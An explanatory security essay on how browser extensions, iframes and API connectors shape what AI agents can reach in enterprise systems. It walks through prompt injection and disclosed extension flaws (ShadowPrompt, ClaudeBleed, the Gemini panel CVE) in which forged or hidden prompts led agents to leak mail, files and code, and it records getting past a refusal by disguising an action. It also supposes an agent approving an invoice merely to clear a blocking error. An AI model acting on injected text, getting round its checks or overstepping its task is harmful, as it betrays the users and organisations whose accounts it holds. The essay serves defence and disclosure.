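# Browser extensions, iframes and API connectors as trust boundaries for AI agents in enterprise systems

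## What stands between an AI agent and an enterprise system

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents inside business applications for jobs such as updating customer records or entering invoices. The model only produces text. Other software turns that text into a click, a form entry or a database change. That software determines how far the agent can reach into the company's systems, and it also affects what the company's records show about who did what.

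Agents reach business applications by two main routes. One is through a web browser in which an employee has already signed in. A browser extension shows the page to the model and carries out the model's clicks. Extensions are add-on programs that can read or change pages and use whatever browser functions their permissions allow. In one such extension, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, the agent works in the employee's own browser "with the accounts they're already signed in to", as the company explains in a help page. The agent can read, click, type, navigate and fill in forms, according to *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

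The other route bypasses the screen and uses an application's programming interface, a set of requests that many applications accept from other programs. A connector is software that lets an agent call this interface with stored or delegated credentials (usually under OAuth, a standard for giving one application access to another without sharing a password). For example, a ledger connector might only let the agent look up a supplier and create a draft entry.

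Product menus do not always distinguish between browser extensions and API connectors. Claude's settings, for example, list the browser extension under "Connectors". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, also blurs the distinction, because the connected tool can be a browser. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which lets a model control a browser through a structured list of the buttons and fields on a page. For security, the label matters less than whose credentials the software uses and what those credentials give access to.

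A hypothetical invoice assistant in an accounts department reads supplier emails in an employee's webmail, checks each invoice against a supplier portal in the same browser, and creates entries in the company's ledger through a connector. It needs only these three applications, but the employee's browser is signed in to them and nine others, including payroll and the customer database.

### The boundaries a browser already keeps

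A trust boundary is a point where data or commands need checking because they pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. A supplier's email crosses one when it arrives, since anyone who knows the recipient's address can send a message to it.

Browsers have enforced their own boundary between origins for decades. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin roughly as the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port in a web address. The portal's login page and its invoice list share an origin. The same portal reached over unencrypted http has a different origin, because otherwise someone tampering with the unencrypted connection could use it to get at the encrypted pages.

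The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin reading or changing content from another. If the employee opens a dubious site in one tab while payroll is open in the next, the site's scripts cannot read the payslips. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes the overall aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. The policy restricts reading content from other origins far more than sending requests to them. As Barth points out, a browser that blocked all requests to other origins would stop people following links to other sites.

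A web page can display a page from another origin inside it by using an iframe. MDN's *&lt;iframe&gt; HTML inline frame element* illustrates this with a street map from one site displayed on another. In the invoice example, the supplier portal might show a scanned invoice in an iframe from a document-hosting firm. The employee sees one page, but the browser treats the portal and the invoice as separate origins. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* gives the general rule that a page may usually embed a page from another origin, but its scripts may not read it.

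Extensions are a deliberate exception. Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions* explains that an extension lists the sites it is meant to work on and, for those sites, can insert its own code into pages and make network requests, among other things.

Origins also do not separate authors, a weakness that matters a good deal for agents. Barth describes a university where every student's home page sits on the same host and so in the same origin, and calls this granularity partly a historical accident. Similarly, a message from the finance director and a message from a stranger both reach the browser as part of the webmail site. This is mostly harmless for a human reader if the site strips out scripts, because the stranger's text cannot do anything by itself.

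In a prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in the content it reads as an instruction and follows it. An attacker might attempt this by adding a line to the foot of a supplier's email that tells any automated assistant to replace the bank account on file. Anthropic's store listing for its extension warns users about "hidden instructions on websites that attempt to hijack Claude's actions". Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* attributes the problem to language models' inability to reliably tell data from instructions, which makes every tool that brings outside text into the conversation a possible route for an attack.

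Trail of Bits, a security firm, tried this on several browsers with built-in agents. In one test, the agent read a document the testers had planted, opened a page on a service where the user was logged in, and leaked a name from that page. The same-origin policy had nothing to block, because the agent had visited the two pages as a person might and no script had read across origins. The firm did not name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gave no success rates, so the tests show that the attack works on some real products but not how often. Vardanyan recounts a similar demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. After a request to summarise a page, text invisible to the user led the agent to fetch one-time passwords from email.

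### Permission and effective authority

An agent that follows the wrong text can usually do more damage than its list of permitted actions suggests. In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority, which people tend to confuse. A permission is an action that a program may take directly on something it can access. Authority covers every effect that the program can cause, including through other programs. "Effective authority" is a clearer name for the second idea, since "authority" has several other meanings in computing.

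In their illustration, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. Alice also has permission to send Bob messages, and she sends him the file's text. Bob still has no permission on the file, but he now has authority to read it, and nobody has broken a rule. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions and partly from Alice's behaviour.

The same thing can easily happen in a ledger. Suppose the invoice assistant's connector may only create draft entries, but a nightly job posts every draft below €500 without review. The assistant then has effective authority to post any entry below €500, which someone who reviewed only the connector's settings would miss.

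Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to work out an upper limit on a program's authority. The cautious method is based only on which programs may interact, and on the assumption that each passes on everything it can. It can rule an effect out but cannot confirm that one is possible. The tighter method also uses knowledge of how some of the programs in between behave. That is reasonable for a connector with two fixed operations, because somebody can read the code. It is much harder to justify for the model, whose behaviour depends on whatever text it has just read. It is probably prudent to treat the model as a program that might pass on anything, and to rely on known behaviour only in the ordinary software around it.

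Programs end up with so much authority partly because of the way people tell them what to work on. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The command "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two files that the shell has already opened, so it could work with access to only those two. (In practice, Unix runs both with all of the user's access.) An employee who types "enter this morning's invoice from the paper supplier" is using the agent like "cp", because the agent has to find the message itself and therefore needs access to the mailbox.

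Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) conclude in *The Structure of Authority* that a program should receive authority "just-in-time" and not "just-in-case". They are sceptical of the usual compromise, a fixed list of rights set when the program starts, because a program's needs change as it runs. Adding rights one by one produces so many security dialogs that the program becomes miserable to use. The problem is worse for agents, which work out their steps as they go. But the objection to a fixed list is weaker for a repetitive job. Even without predicting every click the invoice assistant will make, anyone in the accounts department could say that it never needs access to payroll.

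Anthropic's browser extension prompts the user for approval before Claude acts on a new site. It also uses a blocklist for high-risk sites and automated checks on every action. The prompt controls the agent's permission to act on a site. What the agent could then bring about there depends on the employee's own rights on the site, how well the other checks work, and what further actions the application triggers.

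### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Excess authority does no harm until something misdirects it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the standard account of how that happens, describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, which was stored in a directory called SYSX. The company wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it had the compiler write them to a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT. Staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user learned that the company kept its billing records in (SYSX)BILL and gave that name. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the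 compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Each check worked as its designers intended. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. It "serves two masters", and it could not indicate which one it was acting for when it requested a file. This is why a program is called a confused deputy when somebody induces it to use its own authority for a party who lacks that authority.

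The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when someone else granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. To find the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The invoice assistant can become unsafe in the same way. If the employee signs in to a thirteenth application on Tuesday, an agent that was tolerably safe on Monday gains access to that application, even though nobody has changed the agent.

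Tymshare's engineers tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and not all authority concerned files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A file name alone would not be enough to open a file.

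*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) later gave this problem a general name, ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it, much as a person goes through a door that recognises them without choosing a key. The paper uses "authority" simply for the ability to access a resource, which is narrower than the sense in *Paradigm Regained*. It also simplifies the story by giving the compiler access to the billing file itself. In the original, staff granted the compiler access for one harmless file, and that access covered everything else in the directory, which is closer to the situation of a browser with twelve sign-ins.

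### How well the description fits an agent

Signed-in browsers were confused deputies long before agents used them. A site recognises a signed-in browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each request. *Cookies* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), classes cookies as a form of ambient authority because browsers may attach them to requests caused by another site. An attacker who doesn't know what the cookie contains can therefore choose where a request goes and have the browser authorise it. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and Trail of Bits describes its own cross-site leak as functionally the same because the agents it tested reused the user's cookies automatically.

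The invoice assistant works with the employee's access to twelve applications and reads text written by people who have access to none of them. If a supplier's email mentions a payroll record and the agent opens that record, the browser attaches the employee's cookie, and the payroll system receives a valid request from a signed-in employee. Nothing in the request shows that the supplier's email prompted it. Hardy found the same gap in the compiler's request to open a file.

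The comparison is loose in other ways. The compiler ran fixed code, and the user who misused it controlled only one value, a file name. An agent chooses its own steps, so injected text may change its goal as well as its target, and a developer has no single line in the program where the missing check could go. The people involved also have different roles. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also misused it. The employee who runs the invoice assistant is the likely victim, and the supplier is a third party with no authority of its own to contribute, so the forged web request is a closer comparison than the compiler.

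An agent can also go wrong without being misled. For example, it might approve an invoice because approval clears an error message that was blocking its task. Calling this a confused deputy would stretch the term, since no outsider gained the use of the agent's authority. In both cases, though, the agent's effective authority sets the limit on possible damage.

These differences weaken Hardy's remedy, but it is still useful. If the assistant received only a reference to one email and one supplier's account in the ledger, injected text could not direct it to payroll, but could still cause it to enter a false amount in the right account. Miller and colleagues concede a similar limit for ordinary programs. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion, provided the program keeps track of what each authority is for. A conventional program can do that in code, but a language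 model is not guaranteed to do it when an invoice and an instruction are mixed together in the same conversation.

Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs a browser agent, concludes that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with full user privileges across banking, email and corporate systems. Vardanyan has a commercial stake in the proposed alternative, specialised tools with limits written in code, but arithmetic supports the concern. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures would presumably do better.

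### One invoice, layer by layer

Trail of Bits divides a browser agent's surroundings into four zones: the agent's conversation and local state, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each origin counts separately), and the wider internet. The invoice assistant adds the connector, which has its own credential. Data from a single invoice crosses most of the boundaries between these components.

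| Step | Commands | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for the invoice to go into the ledger | Employee to agent | The request enters the conversation and goes to the model's servers | None beyond the employee's sign-in to the agent |
| The agent opens the supplier's email | Model to extension to webmail | The supplier's text enters the conversation | The browser sends the webmail cookie |
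| The agent checks the portal, which shows the scan in an iframe | Model to extension to portal | Text from two origins enters the conversation | The browser sends the portal cookie, and perhaps one for the document host |
| The agent creates the entry | Model to connector to ledger | Supplier, amount and account number leave the conversation for the ledger | The connector sends its own stored credential |

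In this design the model never sees a password or a cookie. This protects the credentials from theft through the conversation, but injected text can still cause the agent to use them. The conversation is the weak point because it combines content that the browser kept separate. By the third step, it contains text from webmail, the portal and the document host alongside the employee's request, and only the model's judgement distinguishes commands from other text.

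Trail of Bits sorts the crossings by direction. Untrusted text and private data can enter the conversation, and material from the conversation can change something on a website or be sent to the wider internet. The firm sees the real danger in combinations of these crossings. Injected text is a nuisance if the agent can only summarise it, but serious if the agent can also open payroll and then visit an address the attacker chose. The invoice job can't avoid every combination, because the agent has to read strangers' text and then write to the ledger, but it doesn't require access to the payroll page or the attacker's address.

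A layer at these crossings can cause two problems. It may widen authority, giving the agent more power than the task requires, as the browser does when it makes twelve applications available for a job that needs three. It may also obscure actions, so that nobody can later establish what the agent did or why. By the last step of the trace, the ledger has received a supplier, an amount and an account number. If the connector uses the employee's delegated access, the ledger may record the employee as the author, with no sign that an agent chose the values or that an email suggested them. The web partly addresses this problem with an "Origin" field, in which, as Barth specifies, a browser may tell a server which site's script caused a request, but the field has no place for text that a model read two steps earlier.

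The two failures can occur separately. A connector limited to draft entries does not widen an agent's authority, but it obscures who made each entry if it files the work of every agent and employee under one shared account. An extension with access to all twelve applications and a complete log of its clicks widens the agent's authority without obscuring its actions. Signing the browser out of the nine applications the job does not need would sharply cut the assistant's authority, but the ledger would still name the employee as the author of every entry.

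## How a browser extension lets an agent read and act

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) explains that a Chrome extension starts in a sandbox with very little power, and that its developer has to list any further permissions in a manifest, a configuration file that comes with the extension. Chrome asks the user to approve these permissions at installation. Some unlock browser functions, such as opening tabs. Host permissions name the websites on which the extension may work, and a single entry can cover every website.

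A developer can instead request temporary access to one tab, which begins when the user clicks the extension's icon. This access would suit a translation tool, but an agent that moves between sites by itself would need a new click for each site. The invoice assistant's extension has standing access to every site, including payroll.

### The parts of an extension

An extension's background code, which Chrome calls a service worker, runs outside any web page and calls the browser functions that the manifest permits. Content scripts run inside web pages. According to Google's *Content scripts*, they can read and change a page but can call only some browser functions directly, and they use the others by sending messages to the rest of the extension. An agent extension may also have a side panel, a separate page that Chrome displays beside the website, where the user types requests.

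Chrome keeps a content script's variables separate from those of the page's own scripts, but both kinds of script can read and change the same document. If a script on the supplier portal changes an account number on the page, the content script reads the changed number. Google's *Message passing* advises developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script, because a malicious page might compromise the browser process that runs the script. It also recommends limiting the privileged actions that such messages can trigger. An agent's developer can only partly follow that last recommendation, because the agent's purpose is to take privileged actions in response to what pages contain.

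Anthropic lists fifteen permissions for Claude in Chrome and gives a reason for each. Many are minor, such as storing preferences or playing a notification sound. One, "webNavigation", is a safeguard that lets the extension intervene when the user is on a high-risk site. Three others largely determine what the agent can reach.

| Permission | Anthropic's reason | What Chrome allows |
|---|---|---|
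| scripting | Reading text on web pages | Running the extension's code in any page that its host permissions cover, and changing the page as well as reading it |
| debugger | Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | Sending commands to a tab through Chrome's debugging protocol, which also covers network traffic, stored data and running JavaScript |
| nativeMessaging | Working with other Anthropic products on the computer | Exchanging messages with programs outside the browser |

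Chrome grants extensions functions but cannot restrict them to the developer's stated purpose. Google's *chrome.debugger* withholds parts of the debugging protocol for security reasons, but an extension that needs the protocol only to click still gets everything else Chrome offers. Tymshare's compiler similarly gained access to the billing file through a licence that staff had granted for a different file. Like Anthropic's extension, the one described in OpenClaw's *Chrome extension* uses this debugging interface to automate tabs in a signed-in Chrome profile.

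These broad permissions also affect credentials, which the model does not normally see. Anthropic lets Claude read network requests, which it says helps developers. Borah (2026), who works for Akto, a seller of security software for agents, warns in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that such a tool can expose OAuth tokens and session identifiers. An agent with that tool might therefore read credentials that it would otherwise only use.

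An extension that links to a program outside the browser needs a separate manifest on the computer, which gives the program's location and lists the extensions allowed to start it, according to the developer guide Extension.js. Anthropic's help page still describes this link as a future feature, but the company's coding agent, Claude Code, already uses it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, an agent running in a terminal can open any site the browser is signed in to and attach files from the computer to upload fields on web pages. Files can therefore move from an employee's disk to the employee's web accounts.

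To limit this route, Anthropic has Claude refuse to upload files whose names or folders suggest credentials. It also prevents a software project's settings file from turning on the browser link, so that a downloaded repository can't connect the agent to the user's browser. Commands can also travel from the browser to the computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman reported in November 2026 that an extension able to control claude.ai could make Claude's desktop application run code through a feature that Anthropic is retiring.

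### From a request to a click

Suppose the employee types "mark the paper supplier's invoice as received in the portal" into the side panel. In an extension built like Claude in Chrome, the panel sends this sentence to the model on the vendor's servers. The model cannot reach the browser directly, so it replies with a structured request for the page's contents.

The extension then runs a script in the portal's tab and collects the text, buttons and fields. This requires the scripting permission and a host permission for the portal. The scanned invoice sits in an iframe from another origin, where the portal's own scripts cannot read it. The extension can read it because Chrome lets it place a content script in every frame whose address its host permissions cover. It can also attach the debugging interface to embedded frames from other origins, one level of nesting at a time.

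The model receives the page's contents in the same conversation as the employee's request. It then replies with an instruction to click the "Received" button. The extension uses the debugger permission to click, and it positions the click using the screen's dimensions, which it can read through another of its fifteen permissions. The portal's code responds as it would if the employee had clicked.

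Throughout this sequence, Chrome checks only whether the extension holds the necessary permissions. It has no record of what the employee asked for, so it cannot check whether the click serves that request. Anthropic's own software has to do this, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for it:

- In "Manually approve", the user approves each action, or, in the older version of the side panel, a plan that names the sites Claude will use.
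- In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Some rules apply in every mode. For example, Claude must ask before it grants an authorisation, and it must not make purchases or permanently delete files.

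Chrome enforces none of these rules, so a bug in the extension or a mistake by the model can defeat them while the extension keeps all its Chrome permissions. One check can also replace another. When someone runs the browser from Claude Code in its automatic mode and Claude Code's safety classifier approves an action on a site, the extension skips its own check of that site, unless the user's rules deny Claude at least one site. This avoids a duplicate prompt but leaves a single automated judgement where there might have been two checks.

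### Agents built into the browser

Anthropic's main argument for an extension is that it lets Claude use the employee's browser to work with tools that do not connect to Claude. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (Anthropic, August 2026) says that many workplace tools fall into this group, including internal dashboards, older systems and vendor portals. Several browser companies have instead built an agent into the browser itself.

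In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. In one test, they asked each agent to run JavaScript that was not already part of the page. Only Claude for Chrome, as the extension was then called, did so. It ran code both in the main page and inside embedded frames from other origins, for instance to change the background colour. The researchers relate this to a difference in architecture: Claude for Chrome was an extension with access to all domains, whereas browser vendors had integrated the other agents themselves.

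Running JavaScript gives an agent much more power than clicking, even though changing a background colour is harmless. A click can only operate the controls on a page, whereas a script can do nearly anything the site's own code can, such as altering the displayed account number or sending a request that no button would produce. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also got Claude to use JavaScript to change a page after reading instructions in a frame from another origin. A user had to confirm the action in the chat, and the demonstration did not include a working prompt injection. It therefore shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but does not show how hard the injection would be.

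The result for the other six products is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not always tell whether an agent lacked an ability or its model declined to use it. When an agent did not do as asked, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats, but a different prompt or a later version might produce a different result.

Building an agent into a browser does not automatically limit what it can read or do. Firefox's AI mode received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, also built in, followed instructions that the researchers had placed on a page. The advantage of integration is that the browser's maker can write an interface that only passes the page's text to the model, whereas an extension developer has to build an agent from the general-purpose functions that Chrome offers every extension,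 some of which are very broad.

Extensions are easier for outsiders to examine than agents built into the browser. In July 2026, The Hacker News confirmed a reported flaw in Claude's extension by downloading the current version and going through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles (*Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads*, 2026). A company can also read an extension's manifest before allowing installation. A built-in agent has no manifest of its own, so the company depends more on the vendor's description.

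Anthropic now also offers a separate browser inside its desktop application for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop* reports that this browser has no access to the tabs, bookmarks or passwords of the user's main browser. If the invoice assistant worked there, the employee could sign in to webmail and the portal but stay signed out of payroll. Prompt injection would still be possible, but a successful injection could reach fewer accounts. The Chrome extension remains the default for people who already use it, so they would have to change their settings to use the separate browser.

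### How a website addresses an extension

An extension can take requests from websites as well as from its side panel. For example, a website might start a tutorial in the extension by sending a message through a channel that Chrome provides. The developer opens this channel to websites by listing the permitted web addresses under the manifest key "externally_connectable", and a wildcard can admit all the subdomains of a site. Without the key, according to Google, no web page can use the channel, but every other installed extension can.

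A page at a matching address can then send the extension a message and receive a reply. Chrome includes the page's address with the message, and the extension's code can check the address before acting.

Mozilla's developers have discussed adding the same channel to Firefox in the bug report *Implement externally_connectable from a website*. One contributor, rpl, observed that the channel appeals to developers partly because it lets them avoid using a content script on the site, which would trigger a more alarming notice at installation. rpl also asked whether a browser could stop other add-ons, or scripts from other domains, from using a website's access to the channel. Rob Wu replied that it could not, because all the scripts in a page run in the same context, whichever server they came from, and an extension with permission for the site can add scripts indistinguishable from the site's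 own. According to a further comment, Chrome reports the origin of the page that hosts an injected script, not the origin of the script itself.

An origin check shows which site's page a message came from, but not who wrote the code that sent it. If a bank's page loads a script from an analytics firm, a message from that script carries the bank's origin. The check also can't show whether a person wanted the message sent, because a script can send one as soon as the page loads.

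This is tolerable for most extensions, since a forged message might at worst open a settings page. The risk is greater when the message contains a prompt for an agent.

### ShadowPrompt

Koi, a security company that sells software for monitoring browser extensions, found that Claude's extension accepted a type of message containing a prompt, which it passed straight to Claude. Anthropic had designed this message type for a demonstration during the extension's setup, but the extension accepted it from any page on any subdomain of claude.ai.

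One of those subdomains, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted components from another company, Arkose Labs, which Anthropic uses for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Koi's researcher noticed a version number in the address of one component and tried earlier numbers until finding an old version that was still online. This version accepted messages from any website without checking the sender. It also displayed text from those messages as HTML, the code of web pages, without removing anything dangerous, so an attacker could run a script by including it in the text, a type of flaw called cross-site scripting.

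In Koi's attack, a malicious page loaded the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible iframe and sent it a message containing a script. The script ran with the origin a-cdn.claude.ai and sent the extension a prompt, which appeared in Claude's side panel as a request from the user. The victim only had to visit the page. The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because browsers let pages from different origins exchange messages and leave each recipient to check the sender.

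The attack needed both flaws. The scripting flaw let the attacker run code on the CAPTCHA subdomain of claude.ai, and the wildcard made Anthropic's extension accept prompts from that subdomain. Arkose's CAPTCHA component had no authority over anyone's Gmail, but the two flaws let an attacker use it to reach Gmail through the extension.

The extension was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but ShadowPrompt did not need the model to mistake data for instructions. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model has some chance of recognising the hostile text as content, whereas ShadowPrompt presented the text as the user's own message.

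This difference affects how reassuring tests of prompt injection are. Punto Informatico reports that in Anthropic's tests no injection succeeded against three of its recent models, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Those tests concern instructions hidden in material that Claude reads. Anthropic uses one classifier to screen incoming content and another to check each action before it runs, and the software blocks actions that do not match the user's request. If an attacker has supplied the request, an action that carries it out will match. The action check also looks for signs of data theft, so it might still stop some of these attacks, but neither Koi nor Anthropic has published a test of that.

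Koi says the possible consequences include reading Google Drive, exporting chat history and sending email as the user, and that its demonstration obtained a persistent access token for a Google account. Koi has a commercial interest in making extensions look dangerous, and its account ends by offering its product. However, Anthropic confirmed the flaw and changed the extension, so the central finding does not depend on Koi's account alone. Koi describes no attack on real users, although it says over three million people had the extension.

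The repairs took about two months. According to Koi's timeline, it reported the flaw on 26 December 2025 and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. The Hacker News dates the disclosure to 27 December. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a fix that accepted messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. Users needed version 1.0.41 or later to be protected. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because users of older versions remained exposed while the CAPTCHA flaw existed. Koi told Arkose about that flaw on 3 February, and Arkose fixed it on 19 February. The attack no longer worked in a full retest on 24 February.

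With the exact-origin check, the extension stopped accepting prompts from the CAPTCHA subdomain and every other subdomain, so a future scripting flaw on one of them would no longer be enough to send Claude a prompt. But the extension still trusted prompts from claude.ai based only on their origin, so any script running on that site could send one. Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, reported in May 2026 that another security firm, LayerX, had exploited this weakness from another installed extension.

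The fix also left the agent's access unchanged. Borah distinguishes bugs in an extension, which its vendor can repair, from the access the agent has while it works, which those repairs don't reduce. After the January update, Claude could still read and act in every account the browser was signed in to, and anyone who found another way to insert text into the side panel could have used all of that access. Anthropic restricted that route in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar.

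## How other extensions can use or watch the agent

Browser makers try to isolate extensions from one another. Two extensions can change the same web page and send each other messages, but neither can run code inside the other or use its permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hierarchy in which web pages rank below extensions and extensions below the browser's own components. An extension may therefore rewrite a page, but it must not be able to control another extension or a part of the browser.

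An agent can undo this arrangement if it accepts commands from a web page. Claude's extension takes some requests from claude.ai, and the Gemini assistant in Chrome's side panel is itself a web app from gemini.google.com. Other extensions can get permission to change both sites. If the agent obeys a page that another extension has changed, that extension can use the agent's access to everything else, even though its own permissions stay the same.

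Suppose the employee who uses the invoice assistant also installs a small extension that tidies the layout of conversations on claude.ai. Its manifest allows it to run only on that site, but it could still reach payroll through the agent if the agent's software cannot tell the employee's requests from ones the extension has made up.

### ClaudeBleed

In April 2026, LayerX, a browser-security firm that is now part of Akamai, found that Claude's extension could not tell claude.ai's own scripts from scripts added by another extension. LayerX wrote a minimal extension that ran a script as part of the claude.ai page, and Claude's extension accepted the script's prompts because they came from the claude.ai origin. Unlike ShadowPrompt, this attack needed no scripting flaw, since an installed extension can add scripts to the sites listed in its manifest.

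LayerX tested version 1.0.69 of Claude's extension, which Anthropic had released on 22 April. LayerX got Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email on the attacker's behalf and take source code from a private GitHub repository. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude normally asks the user to confirm such actions, but the extension did not tie an approval to a particular action or check that a person had given it.

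Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got past the refusal by changing the page so that the action looked harmless to Claude. Changing a Google Drive page normally requires a script on that site too, so this step may have needed more access than the others.

The extension LayerX used in the attack requested no special permissions, but it did declare a content script for claude.ai, which let it read and change that site. An extension confined to a recipe website could not have done the same. LayerX's claim that any extension could carry out the attack, even one with no permissions, is therefore slightly too strong, though SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* repeats it. The finding is still serious because access to one chatbot's website, which looks like a modest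 request, brought access to email, files and code.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part and added an approval step in Claude's side panel, where a script on a web page cannot click. CyberScoop reports that this made the attack harder and that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

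LayerX considers the fix partial. The new step did not protect people who had chosen the mode then called "Act without asking". The firm also found a way to bypass it in the default mode, in which Claude asks first. In both cases, the extension still trusted messages based on the site they came from.

LayerX recommends that the website and the extension authenticate their messages, for example with signed requests. This may be difficult because another extension's script can pass for the site's own, so it might well be able to read the site's signing key or have the site sign a request for it. LayerX also suggests accepting messages only from named extensions and not from websites at all. This would block such scripts more reliably, but Anthropic could no longer start tasks from its own site.

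### What Anthropic changed next

Later in May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three read the user's data, three are practice exercises for new users, and three work on the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. A hostile extension could no longer ask Claude to send a private repository to a stranger. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the change did not restrict who could call Claude.

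According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold Security, another security firm, reported to Anthropic on 21 May that version 1.0.72 did not check whether a person had really clicked the button on claude.ai that starts a task. Another extension could therefore still start any of the nine tasks. In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran without a prompt. TechRadar reports that one of the tasks has Claude go through a Gmail inbox for promotional messages and click their unsubscribe links.

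Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic mode. The higher score seems too high, because a forged click makes Claude read the user's mail but does not deliver it to the attacker. Scripts on the page cannot see into the side panel. An attacker might do more by also emailing the victim a prompt injection, which the Gmail task would then read. Manifold's demonstration, as The Hacker News describes it, only started a task.

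Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said would remain open until it had a complete fix. Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. Manifold then examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found the relevant code unchanged, which The Hacker News independently confirmed. As of 14 July there was no patch. Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models, as expected for a flaw in the software around the model.

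### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Unit 42 found a related flaw in Chrome itself that an attacker could exploit without getting the model to do anything. Many extensions, including ad blockers, can change a site's network traffic through a browser function called declarativeNetRequest. An extension with this function can add its own code to the Gemini web app in an ordinary tab. Google allows this, and the extension gains little because the app has no special privileges there.

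Chrome also loads the same web app in its side panel. There the browser connects the app to functions that ordinary websites lack, so that Gemini can carry out complex tasks for the user. Chrome did not stop extensions from altering the app in the panel, and any code they added received those functions too. Unit 42 demonstrated that an ordinary extension could:

- start the camera and microphone without asking for consent
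- reach files and folders on the computer
- take screenshots of any site that uses encrypted connections
- show a phishing page inside the panel, which users would take for part of the browser

The user only had to click the button that opens Gemini. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, before Unit 42 published its findings. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-0628, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10.

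This flaw was easier to fix than ClaudeBleed. Chrome loads the panel itself, so it can tell the panel from a tab and block extensions from the panel while still allowing them in tabs. Anthropic's extension has no comparable way to tell the scripts on claude.ai apart. A browser maker is therefore better able to protect a built-in agent than an extension developer is, although Google had overlooked the need to do so in this case.

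Other browser makers had left similar gaps. In September 2026 Forever Security, the endpoint-security company where Weizman works, described how a single extension could exploit the AI features of five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) lists what the extension could do in each. The Chrome flaw was the one Google had fixed in January. In Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent but could not read local files. It gained the most access in Perplexity's Comet, where it could direct the agent, read any file on the computer, see the browsing history and take screenshots.

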